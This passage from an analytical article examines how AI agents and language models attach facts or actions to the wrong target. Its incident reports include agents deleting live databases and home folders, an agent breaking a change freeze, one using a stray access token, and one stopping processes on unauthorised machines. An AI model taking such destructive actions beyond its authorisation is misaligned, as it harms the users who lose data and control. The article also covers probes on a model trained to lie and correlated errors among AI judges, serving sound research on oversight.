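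Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. But Claude itself had replaced the state file, so its record of the session contained a warning. If Claude still linked the state file to the duplicates, that would be close to a misbinding. It may just as well have failed to work out what the replacement meant. Either way, stronger safeguards would have helped. Grigorev accepts the blame for letting the agent run destructive commands and for having too little protection against deletion. He had also put two projects in one setup, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

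A case from September 2026 looks more clearly like a false assumption. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project. The developer had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. Claude Code followed them while cleaning up. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says that it mistook the junctions for real folders. It seems to have correctly targeted the test copy without identifying where the junctions led.

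Futurism describes a similar mistake with family photos. The developer Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted nearly two decades of pictures. The agent said its script had deleted the existing photo folder because the agent thought it was a separate, empty one. If this is right, the agent mistook one folder for two rather than mixing up two real folders. But an agent's explanation of its own error may be wrong, so the commands it ran are better evidence.

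### A live database in the wrong field

The incident that most resembles a swap of roles involved Prisma, a set of tools for managing databases. To plan a change, Prisma can wipe a disposable "shadow" database and replay the real database's history in it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a developer's report that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 ran such a command and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's. Prisma then deleted all 22 of the live database's tables. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the losses included user accounts, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools, though the developer could recover most of the data.

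In Smolensky's terms, the command had a role for a disposable database, and Claude filled it with the live one. If Claude had lost track of which database was live, the error was a misbinding. But Claude may have known that the database was live and not known that Prisma wipes any database put in that role. Researchers could check by replaying the session up to that command and asking the model which database is live and what the command will do to it. A wrong answer to the first question would suggest a misbinding, and a wrong answer only to the second would suggest that the model didn't know what the command does.

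Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames the tools rather than the agents. Madden leads the engineering team behind Prisma and was promoting a new version, so the view is not neutral. But the design was dangerous, because Prisma wiped the shadow database without asking, and its documentation only warned against entering the live database's address as the shadow address too. The developer had also given the agent access to the live database.

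In another case Madden mentions, an agent dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed at the live database. An agent can follow such a file exactly and still act on the wrong target.

The new version of Prisma has no shadow database. It stores a marker in each database that records the database's current structure, and a planned change will not run if the marker is wrong. Unlike the confidence gate, this check does not depend on the model's confidence, so it can stop a mistake made with high confidence. It would not distinguish a live database from a test copy with the same structure.

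### One name for two folders

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. On most systems, $HOME stands for the folder that holds a user's personal files. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the model tried to redefine $HOME as a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026).

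Using one name for two folders can cause interference, and the model may have attached "temporary" to the wrong one. But the new definition of $HOME may also have failed or expired before the deletion. In that case, the model identified the right folder but was wrong about which folder $HOME referred to. The saved commands and their results would show whether the new definition still applied when the deletion ran.

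Missing safeguards also contributed. Sottiaux said the deletions were most common when Codex had full access to the computer and no sandbox, a barrier that limits which files a program can touch. Renascence, citing The Decoder, says OpenAI has since made Codex verify the target of a deletion before running it.

In a case from December 2025, the command itself survives. Willison (2025) reproduces it from a session in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac:

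`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are project folders, and the last is the user's entire home folder. A swap would normally leave out one of the intended targets, but this command appears to include all of them plus the home folder. It looks more like a slip in writing the command than a confusion between two folders.

Agents can also pass a wrong target to each other. In eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the developer Joey Kudish says GPT-5.6 Sol finished a task correctly and then began a cleanup nobody had requested. It gave a second agent a wrong or incomplete path, and that agent, which may have followed its instructions perfectly, started deleting files from Kudish's home folder.

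### Substitutes and guesses

Sometimes an agent can't find the target and picks something else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent listed the jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the list showed who owned each job and the agent chose someone else's, it ignored or misbound the word "my", but if the list showed no owners, the agent was guessing.

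The same source treats such cases as a mixture of overeagerness and honest mistakes. An agent making an honest mistake might take a shared resource for a test resource, or somebody else's branch (a separate line of work on the code) for its own. These mistakes are closer to binding failures, because the agent has a false belief about what the resource is for or who owns it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users intended, though the rate was low. In one case from a simulation based on OpenAI's internal traffic, a user authorised the model to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. When it couldn't find them, it stopped the running processes on machines 5, 6 and 7 and removed working files, without asking. The model acted on the wrong target, but this probably wasn't a misbinding, because it had looked for the right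 names and failed to find them. A minimum confidence score should catch this kind of error, because none of the available machines matched the request.

In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the agent was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match, and while looking for a fix it found an access token in an unrelated file. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the founder's account that a single request then deleted the database and its backups. The agent moved from a test system to a live one, but it also took a drastic step on its own initiative. Tighter limits on the token would have prevented the deletion whether or not the agent knew which system it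 was acting on.

The best-known incident of 2025 fits this pattern even less well. Fortune (2025) reports that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on all changes. Because the freeze covered every live system, the main failure was breaking a rule rather than choosing the wrong target.

None of these reports shows how often agents choose the wrong target. People are far more likely to write about a lost database than about a correct deletion, and they may not notice a wrong edit to a minor file.

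### Overwritten work and wrong clicks

Controlled tests can give an error rate, but most do not isolate the choice of target. In one OpenAI test, an agent must complete a task without overwriting the user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, avoided overwriting slightly less often than GPT-5.5 but matched it on a combined score that also requires finishing the task. An agent can fail this test because it confuses the user's changes with its own, which would be a misbinding, or because it never notices them or considers them unimportant. Asking the agent afterwards who made each change would help separate these causes.

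Agents that use a computer through screenshots must choose a target by its place on the screen. A list of ten files may have ten identical "Delete" buttons, and only the layout links each button to its file. Such a list resembles the rows of similar objects in *InstaBind-Lite*. If the same weakness affects clicking, wrong clicks should land on the next row more often than chance.

Click tests often record only whether the agent hit the target. If an agent is trying to delete a file, clicking the blank space beside the delete button usually does nothing, while clicking the delete button below it deletes a different file, yet the test counts both as a miss. A better test would record what the agent clicked when it missed, and would vary the spacing and number of similar buttons.

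OpenAI trains its models to ask for confirmation before risky actions on a computer. If the agent writes the question itself, the user may not catch a wrong click, because the question will name the file the agent means to delete. A confirmation from the file manager would name the file the agent actually selected.

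## Whether people and automated checks catch binding errors

People usually notice when an agent deletes the wrong folder, because the files are gone. They are much more likely to miss the error when a written answer attributes one drug's trial results to another, because both drugs and the results are real.

Many automated checks mainly look up each part of a text separately. The widely used FActScore splits a text into short statements, looks for each in a trusted source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share the source supports. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) describe a false biography with a perfect score. They asked the open model Llama-2-13b-chat about Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and a man known for American football. The model wrote that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both statements because the swimmer was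 born in 1936 and the other man died in 1970, but neither man has both dates. Citation recall, which measures whether the cited documents support the text, has the same weakness.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, adds two steps. It groups the statements that a reader would take to be about one person, then finds the real person who best fits each group and checks every statement in the group against that person's page alone. If six of ten statements are true only of the swimmer and four only of the other Hanley, FActScore is 100% and D-FActScore is 60%. A real biography that mixed up three men called John Hemming scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

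The D-FActScore study tested five models on 500 names that each belonged to several people. When human annotators did the scoring, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than FActScore for two open models. These models date from 2023, and newer ones probably mix up namesakes less often. FActScore would still miss the mix-ups that occur, because it checks each statement separately.

A wrong name is easier to catch when it appears nowhere in the source. *SEVA* (2026) describes a checker that correctly rejected the claim that Marie Curie discovered penicillin, because the source named only Alexander Fleming. For harder cases, *SEVA* suggests giving more weight to names that don't match the source. That wouldn't catch most misbindings, because the source contains both the right name and the wrong one.

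The order of events can mislead in a similar way. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) built deceptive texts entirely from true statements, rearranged so that one event seemed to cause another. Checkers that split a text into separate facts performed poorly on them.

### One drug's evidence presented as another's

Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, studied this problem in medical question answering. They tested systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and a model answers from the results. If a doctor asks about drug X and the search returns a trial of drug Y, the model may describe the trial as evidence about X. Caruzzo and colleagues call this deceptive grounding and found that such an answer can pass checks for hallucination, faithfulness to the documents and real citations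 all at once.

Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a benchmark that varied the conditions systematically. Under the hardest conditions, the models made this error in 8% to 87% of cases. Error rates were as high as 86.7% for models with extra medical or biomedical training, and the researchers conclude that specialist training makes the problem worse.

Those conditions were meant to cause errors, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. In a deployed system, the researchers found the error in 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs. New drugs have fewer published trials, so a search is presumably more likely to return evidence about older drugs.

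To find the cause of the models' failures, Caruzzo and colleagues removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The models then never attributed one drug's evidence to another, and all the remaining failures were confabulations, in which the models made up the evidence.

This shows that the misattributed evidence came from the documents rather than from the models' memory. It also suggests that confusion between the two drugs is only part of the problem. The models seem to have tended to report something about X either way, using Y's evidence if it was there and inventing some if it wasn't. If they had only mixed up X and Y, removing Y's evidence should have left them with nothing to report. Better binding alone might therefore turn some misattributions into inventions, which would still help because an ordinary hallucination check has a chance of catching an invention.

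Caruzzo and colleagues also tested an entity check, which verifies that the cited evidence is about the drug in the question. Measured against human judgments, it caught 98.7% of real errors (recall), and 97.0% of its alarms were right (precision). At those rates, it would catch about 57 of the deployed system's 58 errors and raise about two false alarms.

However, precision depends on how common the errors are. A check that reached 97% precision on a test set where half the answers were wrong would raise false alarms on about 3% of the correct answers. The deployed system gave about 682 answers without this error, so the check would raise about 21 false alarms, and its precision would fall to 73%. Caruzzo and colleagues weighted the human judgments to correct for how they had sampled the answers, which should limit this problem if the weights reflect ordinary use.

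They write that no existing evaluation framework includes such a check. D-FActScore applies a related idea to biographies by checking each group of statements against only one person.

### True evidence for a different question

Evidence can be about the right entity but answer a different question, and a check on the entity would not catch this. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to name the official winner of the Best Picture award. The agent finds a page about the film initially announced as the winner and answers with that film.

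To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and rewrote them so that the answers changed. They then added true documents about the rewritten questions to the search results and asked three agents the original questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

Tongyi Deep Research had the largest drop, from 69.3% to 52.0% on the XBench benchmark. Tongyi gave the answer to the rewritten question 27% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash fell only from 74.3% to 71.0% on the same benchmark. The planted documents appeared in both agents' search results in every run examined, but Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 of 100 runs and Gemini in only two. Gemini may have done better mainly because it chose better pages to open, rather than because it read more carefully.

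Filtering out unreliable sources can't prevent these errors, because every planted document was true. Telling the agent to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports before using it helped a little. With this instruction, GPT-5 mini gave the answer to the rewritten question 14.3% of the time instead of 20.7%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a company could exploit the weakness by writing accurate product pages that closely match what shoppers ask for, even though the product fails one of their requirements.

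### How a model decides to cite a source

A citation lets a reader check a claim, but it may not show where the model got the claim. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds one. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and gave it one document, which either contained the answer or stated an unrelated fact. The model was supposed to cite the document only if it had used it.

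They then copied activations between the two runs and measured how far each copy moved the model towards citing:

score = (C − U) ÷ (R − U)

R is the model's preference for a citation when given the relevant document, U is its preference when given the unrelated one, and C is its preference after the activations are copied. A score of 1 means the copied activations account for the whole difference between the runs, and 0 means they had no effect.

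In the early layers, the model linked "Uganda" in the document to "Uganda" in the question. Replacing the activations at that one word was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. The activations at the answer were not among the most important. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites may depend partly on a name-matching process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

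If so, a document that mentions drug X in passing but reports a trial of drug Y could trigger a citation for a claim about X. The experiment didn't test this, because the relevant document always contained both the matching name and the answer. Using a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would show whether the name alone triggers a citation. The main experiment also gave the model only one document, so it shows how the model decides whether to cite, not how it chooses between documents. In a test with several documents, the model cited exactly the right ones for only 0.1% of 6,808 questions. Strengthening the parts of the network involved in citing raised this to 2.4%.

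Another approach traces sources through the model's attention instead of relying on its citations. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) does this for summaries of medical records and conversations, and scores how well the source supports each sentence. In one example, a supported sentence scored 0.027 and two partly supported ones scored 0.023 and 0.020. A low score could reveal a sentence with little basis in the source, but a sentence that gives one patient's diagnosis to another could still score well because it draws heavily on the source.

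### Reading the pairings from activations

The propositional probes that Feng and colleagues built read the pairings themselves. From the activations for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", they are meant to produce two statements, WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). They do this in three steps:

1. Four simple probes look for names, countries, occupations and foods at each token. Each probe chooses from a fixed list or reports that nothing on its list is there.
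2. A binding score measures how strongly the activations at an attribute, such as "nurse", match those at each name.
3. Each attribute goes to the name with the highest score.

If "nurse" scores 0.8 with Greg and 0.1 with Laura, for example, the result is WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

The binding score uses only a small part of the activations, called the binding subspace. Feng and colleagues found this subspace by taking passages about two people and making the two people's binding IDs identical, which removed the pairings between names and attributes. They then looked for small changes to the activations of a name and an attribute that, made together, would restore the right answer. If F(x, y) is the probability of a right answer after adding x to the name's activations and y to the attribute's, they calculated the second derivative of F with respect to x and y. The 50 strongest directions, out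 of 5,120, were enough to capture the binding.

To confirm that the model uses this subspace, the researchers swapped its contents between two people in a passage about three. The model then gave each of those two people the other's attribute. The swap worked even when it involved the third person, although the researchers had found the subspace using passages about only two people.

Every passage contained six facts, three about each of two people. The table compares two methods of recovering these facts, using the probes and simply asking the model about each person, by how often each got all six right.

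| Passages | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple template | 100% | 97% |
| Rewritten as a short story | 93% | 55% |
| Story translated into Spanish | 40% | 26% |
| Template, with "Always answer the opposite" added | 7% | 98% |
| Story, with the same line added | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish story, after training the model to lie in Spanish | 0% | 9% |

Asking the model worked better than the probes on ordinary passages, but the probes worked better when something made the model answer wrongly. After the model was trained to lie, the probes rarely got all six facts right on the Spanish stories. But the overlap between their facts and the true facts (the number in both lists divided by the number in either) was still 0.68, compared with 0 when asking the model.

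Some of the probes' errors on the stories came from missing a word rather than pairing words wrongly. The four probes found all the right names in 99% of stories, foods in 85%, countries in 92% and occupations in 88%. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68% of stories. The full method succeeded in 55%, so it got a pairing wrong in roughly a fifth of the stories where it had found all the right words. At that rate, using the method to check a model that rarely misbinds would produce far more false alarms than real ones.

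The probes also can't correct a mistake the model makes while reading. If the model wrongly stores "nurse" with Laura, an accurate probe will report that Laura is the nurse. In Feng and colleagues' test of gender bias, the probes were much less biased than the model's answers but still somewhat biased, which suggests that stereotypes affect how the model binds as well as how it answers.

Feng and colleagues tested the probes in a closed world, meaning they listed every possible name, country, occupation and food in advance. Each category also had only one meaning, so a country was always where someone lived. A sentence such as "Greg moved away from Italy" doesn't fit this scheme. When there were three people, the binding score didn't clearly separate the second from the third. The method also requires access to a model's activations, and Feng and colleagues tested it on only one model, which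 is now old.

Nobody seems to have tried such probes on the errors that Caruzzo and colleagues found. A probe could expose an error if the model's activations still linked the trial to drug Y while its answer attributed the trial to drug X, but it would repeat the error if the activations also linked the trial to X.

### Do models that check each other make the same mistakes?

Asking a second model to check the first requires no access to activations. It works best if the two make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with AI judges that had to choose the better of two answers. They worked out how many independent judges a group is worth:

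effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. When r = 0, the effective number of judges equals n. The main group had ten judges, made up of five small open models with two prompts each, and r was 0.206. The effective number was therefore 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have that correlation, both are wrong on about 4.8% of questions, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The second judge would therefore miss about 60% of the first judge's errors, rather than the 8%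 expected from an independent judge.

Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain part of this, because good judges would all disagree with a wrong label and appear to make the same mistake. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the judges' other errors were independent, the correlation would still be about 0.36. Adding random label errors hardly changed the result for the open models, but those models make many more mistakes of their own, so wrong labels matter less for them.

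Other researchers have found the same general pattern. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found this, and found that models from the same developer share more errors. In Hossain and colleagues' study, however, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from one company, so choosing a checker from another company may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a different kind of automated judge.

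Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones made the judges' errors more independent, raising the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on one benchmark. But a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time on that benchmark, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies, because the greater independence didn't make up for the weaker judges' extra mistakes. On a second benchmark, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

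None of these studies measured binding errors separately, but there are reasons to expect different models to make the same ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same three ways of linking facts in all nine models they tested, and all five models Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested chose the wrong target on the same eight tasks. However, checking an answer can be easier than writing it. A checker that receives one claim and one passage, instead of 20 documents, has fewer entities to confuse.

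A checker may also rely on prior knowledge instead of the source. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced some of the names in the answer keys they gave to AI judges. One key named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and a judge marked the matching answer wrong because of its prior knowledge that the enemy was Shere Khan. These replacements lowered judges' accuracy by as much as 48 percentage points. Relying on prior knowledge could help a checker catch a misbound fact about a famous person, but not about a drug approved after its training.

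### How small error rates add up

Suppose a report links 20 facts to people, drugs or files, and each link has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 links are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of such reports contain at least one error. The table shows the effect of checking, assuming somebody corrects every error the checker finds.

| Check | Wrong links that remain | Reports with an error |
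|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 18.2% |
| Misses a tenth of errors | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Misses half | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Misses 60%, as a judge with correlated errors might | 0.6% | 11.3% |
| Two independent checkers that each miss a tenth | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Two that each miss a tenth, but the second misses 60% of what the first missed | 0.06% | 1.2% |

A second checker that shares the first one's weaknesses still helps, but in this example it leaves six times as many faulty reports uncaught as an independent checker would.

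False alarms add up too. A hundred such reports contain 2,000 links, of which about 20 are wrong. A checker that catches 90% of the errors finds 18 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the correct links, it raises about 20 false alarms, so more than half of its warnings are mistaken. People who see many false warnings may start to ignore the real ones.

The calculation depends on errors being independent within a report. If a model swaps two patients, it may attribute several facts to the wrong person. If each faulty report had five wrong links, the same 1% error rate would affect only 4% of reports, but each of those would be much worse. A checker would also have more chances to notice an error in each one.

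### What human reviewers catch

People can identify wrong-entity errors when they have the sources and know what to look for. Caruzzo and colleagues measured their check against human judgments. Chiang and Lee's annotators separated statements about different people with the same name, but they had the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name, which an ordinary reader would not have.

Some evidence from translation suggests that people catch wrong names more reliably than automated scoring does. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, made seven kinds of changes to human translations, such as replacing the painter Vicente Siso with Pablo Picasso. Native speakers who saw the original text beside both versions preferred the unchanged translation 99.8% of the time across all seven kinds. The researchers also tested programs that score a machine translation by comparing it with a human one.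 When the human translation contained a wrong name, the two best programs gave the machine translation a higher score in 27% and 23% of cases.

The people had a much easier task than someone reviewing a report, because they could compare the two versions. A reviewer sees only the version with the error. The wrong names also came from outside the text, whereas a misbinding uses a name that the reader expects to see.

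The reviewing in *MedAgent-R1* (2026) was closer to ordinary work. Two physicians judged whether 300 claims followed from the medical observations cited for them, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3%. Most disagreements were about claims that needed a small inference. For example, a reviewer might have to infer that a patient whose kidney function measures 72 needs no change in dose, from a label that advises against using the drug below 30. The physicians accepted 82% of such claims and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. Filling in an obvious step is often reasonable, but a reviewer who does so might also assume that a trial result concerns the drug under discussion.

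Patients are less able to check medical answers. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these answers can mislead patients even when every statement is accurate and comes from a real source.

No published study appears to measure how often people catch misbound claims in ordinary reviewing. Researchers could measure this by planting errors in reports and giving reviewers the sources and a realistic amount of time. Half the errors would be facts swapped between two entities in the sources, and half would be invented facts. If reviewers caught fewer of the swaps, misbindings would be harder to notice than hallucinations. Researchers could then repeat the test with the subject of each piece of evidence displayed beside the claim, to see whether this simple aid helps.
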